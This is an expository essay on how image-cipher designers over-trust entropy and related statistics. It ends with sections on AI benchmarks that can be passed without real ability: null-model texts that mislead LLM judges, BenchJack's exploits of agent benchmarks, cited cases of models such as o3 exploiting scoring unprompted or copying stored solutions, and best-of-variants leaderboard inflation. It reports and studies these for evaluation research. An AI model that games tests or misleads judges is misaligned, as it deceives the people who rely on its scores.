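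Their separate argument against chosen-plaintext attacks relies on the pseudorandom numbers changing with the sum of the picture's pixel values. Ma and colleagues broke a cipher that used the average pixel value in a similar way, so this part of the design needs its own analysis, which a high entropy score can't replace.

### More even than random

The highest entropy is also the wrong target. Random images of this size have an average entropy of 7.9972 with a standard deviation of 0.00025, so the encrypted "Lenna" is almost seven standard deviations above that average. Its histogram is also too flat. Shen and Shan report a histogram variance of 101.133. For a 256 by 256 image, this variance equals the chi-square statistic, which averages 255 for random images. Fewer than one in a million billion random images would have a histogram that flat.

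Shen and Shan treat this as a success because they only require the variance to be below 293.25, which rules out histograms that are too uneven. A two-sided test, which also rules out histograms that are too even, would accept variances from about 213 to 301 and reject theirs. The encrypted all-black and all-white pictures also have variances of about 100, so the low variance is not unique to "Lenna".

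In the guessing game that defines a strong cipher, an attacker could use these scores to distinguish the cipher from a random source. The attacker would guess "cipher" whenever a 256 by 256 reply scored above 7.9985. All three of these encrypted pictures score that high, but fewer than one random image in a hundred million would. This doesn't let the attacker recover a picture, but it is a defect that the search created. If the image from step 1 already looked random, the search made the cipher weaker by this standard.

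Even a much weaker form of selection distorts the scores. Suppose someone generates several random 256 by 256 images and reports only the best one:

| Random images to choose from | Typical best entropy score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9972 |
| 10 | 7.9976 |
| 100 | 7.9978 |
| 1,000 | 7.9979 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.9982 |

Picking the best of ten images would be enough to come first in many published comparison tables, although all ten come from the same source. Shen and Shan's search does better than the best of a million because each round builds on the gains of the previous one. Wu, Noonan and Agaian (2018) write in *Shannon Entropy based Randomness Measurement and Test for Image Encryption* that once an image is sufficiently random-like, it makes no statistical difference whether it scores 7.9911 or 7.9912.

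Adding NPCR or UACI to the fitness function repeats the same error if the search maximises them. Both can reach 100%, but the values for random images are 99.6094% for NPCR and about 33.46% for UACI. A sensible fitness function would penalise distance from the random value in either direction. Even then, a search could produce scores closer to that value than chance normally would.

### Goodhart's law

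The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to all kinds of measures. They usually say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, which is how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it in 1997 when writing about university audits.

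A search for the highest entropy uses only the counts of grey values, so it can flatten the histogram of a weak cipher about as easily as that of a strong one. Weak ciphers often passed the entropy test even without such a search. If nearly all of them pass after one, a pass is almost no evidence of whether the cipher that produced the image is weak or strong.

A milder form of this selection happens without a genetic algorithm. If journals and readers expect a new cipher to have higher entropy than earlier ones, designers have a reason to keep adjusting it until it does. *Image Encryption Algorithm Based on Dynamic Rhombus Transformation and Digital Tube Model*, published in 2025, treats slightly higher entropy than existing algorithms as further confirmation of better security.

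The damage a search does depends on what it can change. Shen and Shan's program chooses among finished cipher images, whereas a program that tunes a chaotic map changes how the cipher works and could in principle make it stronger. The designer can then hold the tuned values fixed and compute the score on new pictures. Because those pictures played no part in the tuning, this would be a held-out test, and the score would regain some of its value as evidence.

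Some designs tune the cipher separately for each message. *A Novel Chaotic System for Text Encryption Optimized with Genetic Algorithm* (2020) adjusts two coefficients of its map to each plaintext. If the reported score in such a design is also the fitness function, there are no held-out results, because the program has optimised every reported output for that score. Developers have much the same problem when they train an AI model against a safety test and then report its score on that test.

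### Using the score to decide whether to encrypt further

Shariatzadeh, Rostami and Eftekhari (2022), in *An Adaptive Image Encryption Scheme Guided by Fuzzy Models*, use the entropy score to help decide whether an image needs further encryption. Their program first scrambles the image with a chaotic map and computes the entropy. It then combines the entropy with the level of security the user asked for, using fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with degrees of "low" and "high". The image goes through a further stage, based on AES, only if the resulting rating is too low.

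This rule is worrying because it makes a good entropy score a reason to encrypt less. Photographs encrypted with Stanek's Deliberately Weak Cipher scored the same as random static, so this kind of check could not have shown that the cipher needed more work.

The program then measures NPCR and UACI and repeats another step, up to 15 times, until those are high enough too. It stops at a threshold rather than searching for a maximum, which may be why its six entropy scores, from 7.9971 to 7.9977, are ordinary for random images of 256 by 256 pixels. But three of the six pictures have NPCR values of 99.79%, 99.84% and 99.85%, between 7 and 10 standard deviations above the random average. At 99.85%, about 98 pixels matched, when chance would give about 256. The repeated step may well be the cause, though the published results don't isolate its effect. Shariatzadeh and colleagues take their NPCR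 values as a sign of better performance than other algorithms.

Their comparison with AES must contain an experimental error. They list an average entropy of 7.9897 for AES in CBC mode, a standard method in which each block depends on the ones before it. Output from properly used AES should look random, but this figure is about 30 standard deviations below the average for random data. They also report an NPCR of 0.00152%, which means that only one pixel in 65,536 changed, but changing one input pixel in this mode scrambles at least a whole block of 16 pixels.

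### Neural networks trained to flatten the histogram

Designers have recently carried the same target over to machine learning. Yang, Ping and Xu (2025), in *FlowCrypt*, trained a neural network to encrypt and decrypt photographs. Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Part of their loss measures how well the right key recovers the picture. Another part concerns only the cipher image:

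cipher loss = D(p ‖ uniform) + |r|

Here r is the correlation between neighbouring pixels, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the histogram p is from a flat one. With 256 grey values and logarithms to base 2, D equals 8 − H, so lowering D is the same as raising the entropy score H.

The trained network's cipher images had an average entropy of 7.9934 over 1,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels. This is below the average for random images, whereas Shen and Shan's search scored above it. The pictures are in colour, so the random average is 7.9972 if the score covers one colour channel and about 7.9991 if it pools all three. In both cases the network's histograms are clearly less even than random ones, and with 1,000 images the gap is too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues write that their entropy is better than that of both rival methods, but their table gives one of those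 rivals 7.9989.

Yang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, decrypting pictures with a wrong key and comparing the results with the originals. The structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.5521. In the same paper, an older chaotic cipher scores about 0.007 when decryption fails because the cipher image was damaged. Structural similarity depends on local patterns of light and dark, so 0.55 suggests that a good deal of the picture survives decryption with the wrong key. The entropy and correlation of the cipher image would not have revealed this.

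*Image Encryption Algorithm Based on Convolutional Neural Networks and Dynamic S-Box Generation* (2026) uses a neural network to generate the tables that replace one pixel value with another. It claims that entropy, NPCR, UACI and similar measures "proved that the method is robust", and describes the method as more resistant to cryptanalysis than AES. None of those measures involves trying to break either cipher.

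### A broken cipher with genetic operators

Wong, Yap and colleagues (2020), in *Cryptanalysis of genetic algorithm-based encryption scheme*, published a known-plaintext attack on an image cipher by Biswas and colleagues. The attack shows that genetic operators don't guarantee the security that designers claim for them, but it probably isn't direct evidence against searching for high entropy. The paper's abstract describes crossover and mutation as ways of mixing data and doesn't mention a search for a high score. A cipher can use both operations as ordinary encryption steps without computing a fitness function.

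Biswas and colleagues had claimed 448-bit security, meaning that an attacker would need about 2⁴⁴⁸ steps. According to the abstract, the attack reduces this to "264.28-bit security", which would still put it far beyond any computer. But that figure may be a misprint for 2^64.28 steps, which a well-funded attacker could manage.

### The case for tuning

Designers do have a good reason to tune chaotic maps. Kaur argues that badly chosen parameters make the keys from these maps vulnerable, and the logistic map shows how. It produces each number from the last one by the rule

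x(n+1) = μ x(n) (1 − x(n))

With μ = 3.2, the sequence soon alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. A keystream made from it would repeat those two values across the whole picture. Shen and Shan give the chaotic range as roughly 3.57 to 4, but that range contains narrow gaps, such as the one near 3.83, where the sequence settles into a cycle of three numbers. Entropy can help catch such failures, because a keystream with so few values will often leave the histogram visibly uneven.

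This is an argument for using the score as a filter. A designer could discard parameters that give abnormally low scores and choose among the rest on other grounds. The argument is not a reason to prefer a score of 7.9978 to one of 7.9972.

To show that tuning improves security, designers would need to compare the tuned cipher with a version whose parameters they drew at random from the chaotic range. They should fix both versions in advance and test them on new pictures and keys. Independent cryptanalysts should then attack both with the same effort and report how much data and computing time each attack took. If the parameters are part of the secret key, the designers should count only the values that the tuning would keep when they calculate the size of the key space, because an attacker who knows the procedure can ignore the others. Kaur supports the tuned schemes mainly by comparing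 their statistics and speed with those of earlier methods, but these comparisons can't show whether the tuned versions are harder to break.

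## An improved entropy test and what it got wrong

Wu and colleagues designed an entropy test that avoids several of these faults. Their preprint dates from 2011, although copies now carry the year 2018. They wanted to decide whether a cipher image is random enough, rather than rank ciphers by the last decimal of a score. Their test partly accounts for where pixels are, and it has a pass mark derived from random images. It was an improvement, but they then used it to argue that ciphers such as AES are unsuitable for pictures and that a cipher all three of them had helped design does better.

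### Entropy in small blocks

The test, usually called local entropy, works as follows:

1. Choose a number of small blocks at random from the cipher image, without overlaps.
2. Compute the entropy of each block separately.
3. Average the results.
4. Compare the average with the value expected for random images, and reject the cipher image if it is too low.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues used 100 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Each block has 256 pixels to share among 256 grey values. In random static, about 94 of the values will be missing from any given block and others will turn up two or three times, so the block's entropy is well below 8. If n is the number of pixels in the block with a particular grey value, then

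average entropy of a random block = 8 − average of n log₂ n

where n varies as it would if every pixel had a 1 in 256 chance of taking that value. This comes to 7.1750, with a standard deviation of 0.0524 for a single block. Averaging 100 blocks divides the standard deviation by √100, which gives 0.00524. The pass mark was 7.1628, and only 1% of random images would score lower.

The preprint illustrates the need for such a test with a picture of a rabbit. A cipher encrypts the picture block by block but uses a weak key for the blocks that contain the ears. The ears remain visible, so anyone can tell the picture shows a rabbit, yet the entropy score of the whole cipher image is 7.99373.

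That score looks good only because it is close to 8. For a 256 by 256 image it is about 14 standard deviations below the random average, and it would be too low for any picture larger than about 170 by 170 pixels. Comparing the ordinary score with that of random static would probably have flagged the rabbit image. A better example in the preprint is an artificial image called "Pattern", whose pixels are in a regular order that the whole-image score cannot detect. The image reaches the maximum entropy when measured as a whole but scores far below random static in small blocks.

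Local entropy can also be used to judge ciphers that only move pixels. Wu and colleagues shuffled a black-and-white logo of Tufts University within squares of different sizes. With only two pixel values, random static averages 0.9972. The logo scored 0.458 before shuffling, 0.550 after shuffling within squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and 0.873 with squares of 128 by 128. Moving whole rows and columns, which leaves a visible mesh, gave slightly lower scores at every size. These results agree with what people see in the pictures. No shuffle of this logo could score much above 0.87, because about 29% of its pixels are one colour and 71% the other, and shuffling doesn't change those proportions.

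The test can still miss a small weak area. A hundred blocks cover 39% of a 256 by 256 image but only 10% of a 512 by 512 one. If ten of the 1,024 blocks in the larger image were readable, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten more than a third of the time. Like the ordinary score, local entropy can't show that a cipher has too few keys.

### Twenty-eight pictures and five ciphers

Wu and colleagues used five ciphers to encrypt 28 greyscale pictures from the University of Southern California's collection. Three of them, AES, Blowfish and Twofish, are general-purpose ciphers, which the researchers ran with commercial encryption software. The other two, 3DCat and Sudoku, are image ciphers, which they ran with the original code. 3DCat is a chaotic cipher from 2004. Sudoku is the researchers' own cipher and uses a Sudoku grid to move and replace pixels.

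If a cipher's output looked random, about 0.28 of the 28 pictures should fail on average. Blowfish failed on 12 pictures, Twofish on 11, AES on 10, 3DCat on two and Sudoku on none. The researchers took this as support for the claim that "block ciphers for binary data are inappropriate to encrypt image data". Here are the scores for seven of the pictures:

| Picture | Plain image | Blowfish | AES | Twofish | Sudoku |
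|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.330 | 2.132 | 2.469 | 2.562 | 7.187 |
| Resolution chart (5.1.13) | 1.158 | 4.518 | 4.942 | 4.917 | 7.186 |
| Test pattern | 1.626 | 4.324 | 4.780 | 4.781 | 7.193 |
| Grey bands (gray21) | 1.950 | 5.208 | 5.392 | 5.456 | 7.199 |
| Photograph 7.1.02 | 3.130 | 7.163 | 7.167 | 7.163 | 7.183 |
| Moon's surface (5.1.09) | 5.897 | 7.037 | 7.017 | 7.029 | 7.180 |
| "Elaine" (photograph) | 6.246 | 7.166 | 7.161 | 7.161 | 7.174 |

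AES's four lowest scores are for the ruler, the resolution chart, the test pattern and the grey bands, all artificial pictures with large flat areas. The preprint doesn't give the software's settings, but these scores suggest that the software encrypted every block separately, so that flat areas produced repeated blocks, as probably happened in Rana and colleagues' comparison. If so, Blowfish should have lower entropy on these pictures than AES and Twofish, because a repeated block of 8 bytes contains fewer different values than one of 16. Blowfish does score lowest of the three on all four pictures.

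The same three researchers, Wu, Agaian and Noonan, soon published more direct evidence in *A New Randomness Evaluation Method with Applications to Image Shuffling and Encryption* (2012), which used a different statistic on the same 28 pictures. They drew many pairs of pixels from each cipher image and checked whether the average difference within a pair was close enough to 85.33, the value for random static. They made 1,000 checks per run and kept the best of ten runs. Random static should pass about 95% of the checks in a typical run and about 96% in the best of ten.

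They ran AES in two modes. In electronic codebook (ECB) mode, which encrypts each block separately, AES failed on the same four artificial pictures and passed on the other 24. Only 30% of the checks succeeded on the ruler, and between 49% and 63% succeeded on the other three failed pictures. In CBC mode, which links the blocks together, AES passed on all 28 pictures, with at least 95.6% of the checks succeeding on each. The researchers rightly concluded that ECB mode is insecure for images. This should have led them to revise their earlier conclusion about block ciphers in general, but they don't return to it in the letter.

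Repeated blocks don't explain everything in the earlier experiment. AES, Blowfish and Twofish also failed on all five of the other 256 by 256 pictures, with scores between 7.017 and 7.043, or 25 to 30 standard deviations too low. These are photographs, which contain few identical blocks, and AES passed on them in the 2012 letter even in ECB mode. On the ruler, AES scored only 2.469, but ECB mode with one byte per pixel would repeat the same 16 or so values along every row of a flat area, which gives an entropy of nearly 4. The commercial software probably did something else to the pictures too, perhaps when it read or saved the files.

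So the local entropy test correctly detected that these cipher images were far from random. The mistake was to blame the ciphers without checking how the software had used them. Encrypting the same pictures with AES in CBC mode would have been an easy check.

### Scores that were too high

Wu and colleagues rejected only scores that were too low. Sudoku's score for the grey bands, 7.1994, is about 4.7 standard deviations above the average for random images. A random image would score that far above or below it about three times in a million.

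Sudoku also scored 3.4, 2.4 and 2.2 standard deviations too high on the test pattern, the ruler and the resolution chart. Its four highest scores were on the four pictures where AES scored lowest. So Sudoku's output seems to depend on the picture too, but flat areas make it more even than random static, whereas they make AES's output less even. One possible reason is that a completed Sudoku grid contains every symbol equally often. If traces of the grid survive in the cipher image, they would flatten the histogram, and a plain background would do little to hide them.

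At the same 1% level, a two-sided test would have accepted scores from 7.1615 to 7.1885. Sudoku would have failed on the grey bands and the test pattern, giving it two failures, the same number as 3DCat.

The researchers were also too lenient with 3DCat, which they called a borderline case. They allowed that their 1% error rate might really be as high as 8.7%, which would make two failures in 28 unremarkable. But they didn't consider how far the two failing scores were from the random average. The scores were 5.5 and 6.4 standard deviations below it, and chance would almost never produce either. With a two-sided test, every cipher in the experiment failed on at least two pictures, and none of the results is a good reason to prefer an image cipher to AES.

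### A pass mark that random images usually miss

Wu and five co-authors published a version of the test in a journal in 2013, and designers of image ciphers still use it. They usually take 30 blocks of 1,936 pixels and accept an average entropy between 7.901901 and 7.903037. The upper limit fixes the fault that let Sudoku pass. *Topology-Evolving Image Encryption Algorithm Utilizing 2D Rosenbrock–Schwefel Hyperchaotic Map*, a 2026 paper, describes the range as a 95% confidence interval.

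The range is far too narrow for that. The entropy of a random block of 1,936 pixels has a standard deviation of about 0.0087, so the average of 30 blocks has a standard deviation of 0.0087/√30, or about 0.0016. A 95% interval should run from roughly 7.8994 to 7.9056. The range in use is less than a fifth as wide and contains only about 28% of random images. The error probably came from dividing by 30 instead of √30, which gives a range of the same width.

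A strong cipher should therefore fail this test about seven times in ten. In *A Novel Chaotic Image Encryption Scheme Armed with Global Dynamic Selection*, the proposed cipher passes on 26 of 28 pictures, and two rivals pass on 24 and 20. Of 28 random images, about eight would pass, and the chance of 26 or more passing is around one in a trillion. *Securing digital images* reports passes on all four of its pictures and treats this as a sign of good security, but four random images would all pass less than 1% of the time. *Image encryption with 6D hyperchaotic system and vision transformer autoencoder* also reports that all its encrypted outputs meet the criterion.

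Something other than good encryption must explain so many passes. After a failure, a designer can draw new random blocks or use a new key, and repeating this would produce a long list of passes. Some designers may also have calculated the score differently. For instance, only 25 blocks of 44 by 44 pixels fit into a 256 by 256 image without overlapping, so anyone who uses 30 blocks of that size has to change the blocks' shape or let them overlap. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

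In the 2012 letter, Wu and colleagues recommended encrypting a picture again with another key if the result misses the expected score. This would rarely make a difference with a strong cipher, but with a weak one it would discard the failures from which the user could have noticed the weakness, much as a search for high entropy does.

### Randomness tests in the AES competition

Statistical tests have been more useful to people who also try to break the ciphers. *Randomness Testing of the Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Algorithms* (Soto, 1999) describes how NIST tested the 15 designs competing to become AES. The testers encrypted blocks of almost all zeros or almost all ones, rather than relying on typical pictures or text. They also used keys with the same patterns and measured how the output changed when they flipped a single bit of the key or the plaintext. They analysed nearly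 29 billion bits and obtained almost 12,000 test results.

One candidate, HPC, clearly failed. In the worst tests, 92 of 384 sequences looked non-random after a one-bit change to the key, when no more than nine should have. Cryptanalysts in Leuven had already found that about one in 256 of HPC's keys was equivalent to another key, and the tests supported their finding. A good statistical test can thus detect a fault in how a cipher uses its key if the testers vary the key.

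The tests also produced doubtful results for five other candidates, including Twofish and RC6. After running more simulations, Soto judged that the results for those two were statistical anomalies, and both ciphers became finalists. Among thousands of results, a few will look bad by chance, so the obvious response is to repeat the test on new data. The testers keep the original failure on record and use the new data to find out whether it was real, which is different from drawing again until an image passes.

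The other nine candidates showed no deviation from randomness. They included Rijndael, the eventual winner, but also MAGENTA and LOKI97, for which cryptanalysts had already published attacks faster than trying every key. With the tests alone, NIST couldn't have told these designs apart. It chose Rijndael after rival teams and outside researchers had spent several years publicly trying to break the candidates. NIST later published its tests in a guide, SP 800-22, and announced in 2022 that it would revise the guide.

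### Tests on ciphers with fewer rounds

Researchers can weaken a cipher by running fewer of its rounds, and see how many rounds it takes for the output to look random. In *Large-scale randomness study of security margins for 100+ cryptographic functions* (2022), Klinec, Sýs and colleagues did this for 109 ciphers, hash functions and random number generators, using 414 statistical tests. They compared the largest number of rounds at which the tests could still detect a pattern with the largest number reached by published practical attacks.

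| Function | Rounds in the full version | Rounds with a pattern the tests detect | Rounds in published practical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Serpent | 32 | 3 | 5 |
| SIMON | 68 | 19 | 26 |
| SHA-1 | 80 | 18 | 80 |
| GOST (block cipher) | 32 | 29 | 20 |

The patterns usually fade gradually. For one kind of input to SIMON, 88% of the tests detected a pattern after 11 rounds, 44% after 15, 7% after 18 and none after 19. For most well-studied functions, people have found attacks on more rounds than the tests can detect patterns in. With SHA-1, the tests detect no pattern after 18 of its 80 rounds, but cryptanalysts have broken all 80.

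The tests occasionally get further. When the researchers fed GOST a series of keys made mostly of zeros, the tests detected a pattern in 29 of 32 rounds, compared with 20 in the literature. They used a gigabyte of output to reach 29 rounds, and with 10 megabytes they reached 21. Results like this depend heavily on the choice of inputs, so a designer who tests one encrypted photograph under one key gets very little of the benefit.

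The study also contains an extreme example of a weak function whose output looks random. Klinec and colleagues took numbers from a strongly biased source, cubed each one and kept the remainder after division by a large prime number. They generated ten streams of a gigabyte each, and a very large set of specialised tests found no pattern in any of them. This was a much harder check than the few simple statistics that Stanek's deliberately weak cipher passed. But the function has no key, and anyone who knows the prime can reverse it by calculating cube roots. It is a building block of MiMC, a real cryptographic function that repeats it many times and adds other ingredients.

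Klinec and colleagues still defend the tests as a "simple automated first step" in cryptanalysis, and their results support that. The tests are easy to run and repeat, they find faults, and several functions with small margins in the study also have published attacks. Designers of image ciphers would tell readers more by reporting how many rounds they can remove before patterns appear than by reporting another score for the full cipher. A cipher whose output shows patterns with just one round removed probably has a small security margin, though a large margin wouldn't prove that a cipher is strong.

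The researchers also measured how often their tests raise false alarms by running them 75,000 times on output from the full version of AES, which they used as a reference for good random data. When used properly, AES produces output random enough to calibrate hundreds of tests, even though it had seemed unfit to encrypt a picture of a ruler in the experiment on 28 pictures.

### Longer checklists

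Because the usual statistics are weak, some researchers have asked designers to report more. Álvarez and Li proposed 17 rules for chaotic ciphers in 2006. Özkaynak proposed a 12-step checklist in 2018, after noticing that many designs that relied on NPCR and UACI turned out to be weak. Murillo-Escobar, Meranza-Castillón and colleagues (2019) extended these lists to 20 points on security, cost and implementation in *Suggested Integral Analysis for Chaos-Based Image Cryptosystems*. They had found that papers from 2015 to 2019 mostly reported the same basic statistics, and that the rest of the analysis varied too much for readers to compare the ciphers.

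A good checklist can make designers look at things that no statistic of a cipher image measures. The first point on the checklist by Murillo-Escobar and colleagues is that a cipher should have more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys. They also ask designers to check that their chaotic maps behave chaotically for the keys they allow, and to define keys in a form that people can use. Some ciphers instead have keys of 135 decimal digits spread over nine numbers.

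They discuss a practical problem with making the keystream depend on the picture, a common defence against chosen-plaintext attacks. The recipient needs some information about the original picture, such as a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from it. If the sender includes this information in the cipher image and it is damaged in transit, the recipient may be unable to recover the picture at all. A cipher with this problem can still have high entropy and NPCR scores.

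But completing the list doesn't make a cipher secure, and Murillo-Escobar and colleagues say that their guideline "does not guarantee security". Their three new security checks are also statistics, including another measure of how even the histogram is. A designer can report all three without anyone trying to break the cipher.

Readers also need to check the answers. To justify the minimum of 100 bits, Murillo-Escobar and colleagues estimate that a supercomputer would need about 2 × 10²³ years to try every key. At the speed they give, the correct figure is about 200 million years. They seem to have left out a factor of 10¹⁵ when converting the computer's speed. A 100-bit key would still resist that computer, so the recommendation still holds, but the estimate greatly overstates the safety margin.

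They also repeat the claim that AES is unsuitable for images, this time arguing that a small change to the picture doesn't spread far enough. If two nearly identical pictures are encrypted with AES in CBC mode using the same starting value, the cipher images will be identical up to the block containing the change. But CBC mode should be used with a new random starting value for every picture. Even two encryptions of the same picture should then differ at about 99.61% of their pixels.

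## AI benchmarks that can be passed without the ability they claim to measure

Nobody can define a helpful or safe AI model as exactly as cryptographers can define a strong cipher, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If each task has one right answer, a simple program can score the results. For open-ended questions, many benchmarks use an automatic judge, a second language model that rates each answer or picks the better of two, because human judges are slow and expensive. Leaderboards rank models by score, and a high place on a popular one is good publicity.

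### A model that ignores the question

The closest AI counterpart to Stanek's deliberately weak cipher is the null model, a program that returns the same text whatever the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, ran null models on three chat benchmarks that were popular at the time, with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500 questions), the judge compares each answer with a reference model's, and the tested model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. On MT-Bench (80 questions), the judge marks each answer out of 10.

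The researchers first tried texts that asked or argued for a high rating, but the judge chose these less than 1% of the time. They then wrote a text that confused the judge about what it was comparing, and refined it with an automatic search that used a few questions from a public collection and none from the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Null model before the search | Null model after the search | Best verified real model at the time |
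|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for answer length because automatic judges tend to score long answers higher, which developers could exploit. The null model's text was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate, which was 76.9% before adjustment.

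The evidence for using GPT-4 as the judge in AlpacaEval was good. GPT-4 ranked models in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.97. But that comparison covered only genuine attempts to answer the questions, so it couldn't show how GPT-4 would score text written to mislead it.

The null model and the weak cipher are both known-weak controls that scored as well as the best systems, so neither score reliably separated systems that have the property from systems that lack it. The problem is less severe for the chat benchmarks. Stanek's cipher matched random static on photographs without any tuning for the score, while the simple null models failed almost every comparison. A high score on these benchmarks was therefore decent evidence of ability if the developer hadn't tried to exploit the judge. Anyone who read a few of the null model's answers would also have noticed the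 problem immediately, whereas the weak cipher's output looks like static.

Zheng and colleagues tried two defences. Keeping the judge's exact instructions secret and publishing only paraphrases didn't help. A text tuned on paraphrases still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real instructions, with a small Llama 3 model as judge. A filter for unnatural-looking text didn't flag the version of the text from before the search. With either of two Llama 3 models as the judge instead, that version won less than 3% of comparisons, but a new search against each of those judges raised the figure to about 95%.

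These results are now mainly of historical interest because the judge is three years old. Arena-Hard-Auto now has a second version, with 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts and newer judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a listing in the software directory SourcePulse. New prompts alone would not have stopped the null model, because its text didn't depend on the prompts. The old text may well fail against the newer judges, but only a new search for such text would show whether the method still works.

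### Agents that score without doing the task

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs, editing files or using websites. A program often checks the result, so there may be no judge to mislead, but the program can have its own faults. The presentation *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports implementation flaws in more than half of the benchmarks its researchers reviewed. One of these was τ-bench, a simulation of customer service that an agent could pass by doing nothing. This resembles the weak cipher more than Zheng and colleagues' result does, because the agent can pass without anyone trying to mislead the checker.

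Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find ways of scoring highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). Each method had to work through the official evaluation procedure and use only information and actions available to the model under test. BenchJack found a working method for each of the ten benchmarks it audited, and on nine it reached a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because that benchmark combines several quite different kinds of task.

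| Main fault | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scoring program share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| The scorer trusts results that the agent can influence | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The agent can reach the answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The scoring rule accepts wrong or empty work | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
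| The scorer runs material that the agent supplies | NetArena, AgentBench |

BenchJack listed 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. One flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score unreliable, so how many tasks a flaw affects matters more than the total number of flaws.

The audit shows what scores are reachable, but not that developers reached their published scores this way. Wang and colleagues do cite real cases. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the solution from the project's stored history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. They also cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7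 Sonnet exploit the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs without being told to cheat.

Wang and colleagues propose that benchmark designers run trial attacks before release and use a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions on topics such as isolation, permissions and scoring rules. They also had a coding agent patch each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all the original methods, but BenchJack usually found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of patching, that share was zero on two of the four (WebArena and OSWorld) and below 10% on the others (AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro). SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first patch. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers have to rebuild a benchmark if its agent and scorer are too closely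 connected.

Even a rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no more ways to get a high score without the ability. This is still much better evidence than most benchmarks have, because someone has at least tried to find them.

### Picking the best of many variants

A leaderboard can also overstate a model's ability even when every answer is genuine. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, members of the public type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants and then published only the best. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

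This inflates scores. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. Against an equally good opponent, each vote is a coin toss. On the usual rating scale, a copy's score after n votes then has a standard deviation of roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the best copy will score about 1,217.

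| Identical copies tested | Average best score after 1,000 votes each | Average best score after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,204 |
| 10 | 1,217 | 1,210 |
| 27 | 1,222 | 1,213 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1,214 |

This is the same effect as choosing the random image with the highest entropy. A model with a 17-point lead should win only about 52% of votes against its rival, but that lead can put it several places higher on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

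LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores have overlapping margins of error and so don't indicate different performance. That is correct, since the margins were about 20 points either way and chance could easily produce a gap of 17. But a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that chance variation.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants should raise the maximum score. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation for identical copies gives 14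 points, so LMArena's estimate is much more plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

LMArena adds that this overestimate shrinks as new votes arrive. If the best of ten copies has 1,000 votes from private testing and collects 2,000 more after release, pooling them reduces the average overestimate from 17 points to under 6. Using only the new votes would remove it. LMArena also argues that real variants differ in quality, and that it is good to help developers find their best one. Choosing a better variant does produce a real gain, at least in the sense that voters prefer it.

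It is harder to tell whether voters' preferences reflect general ability. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure what would happen on the Arena itself. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs the leaderboard.

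Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires neither. Developers may still test multiple variants and receive the results privately, but if they then release a model tested this way, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove most of the luck from the score, but readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried.

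### Safety scores and general capability

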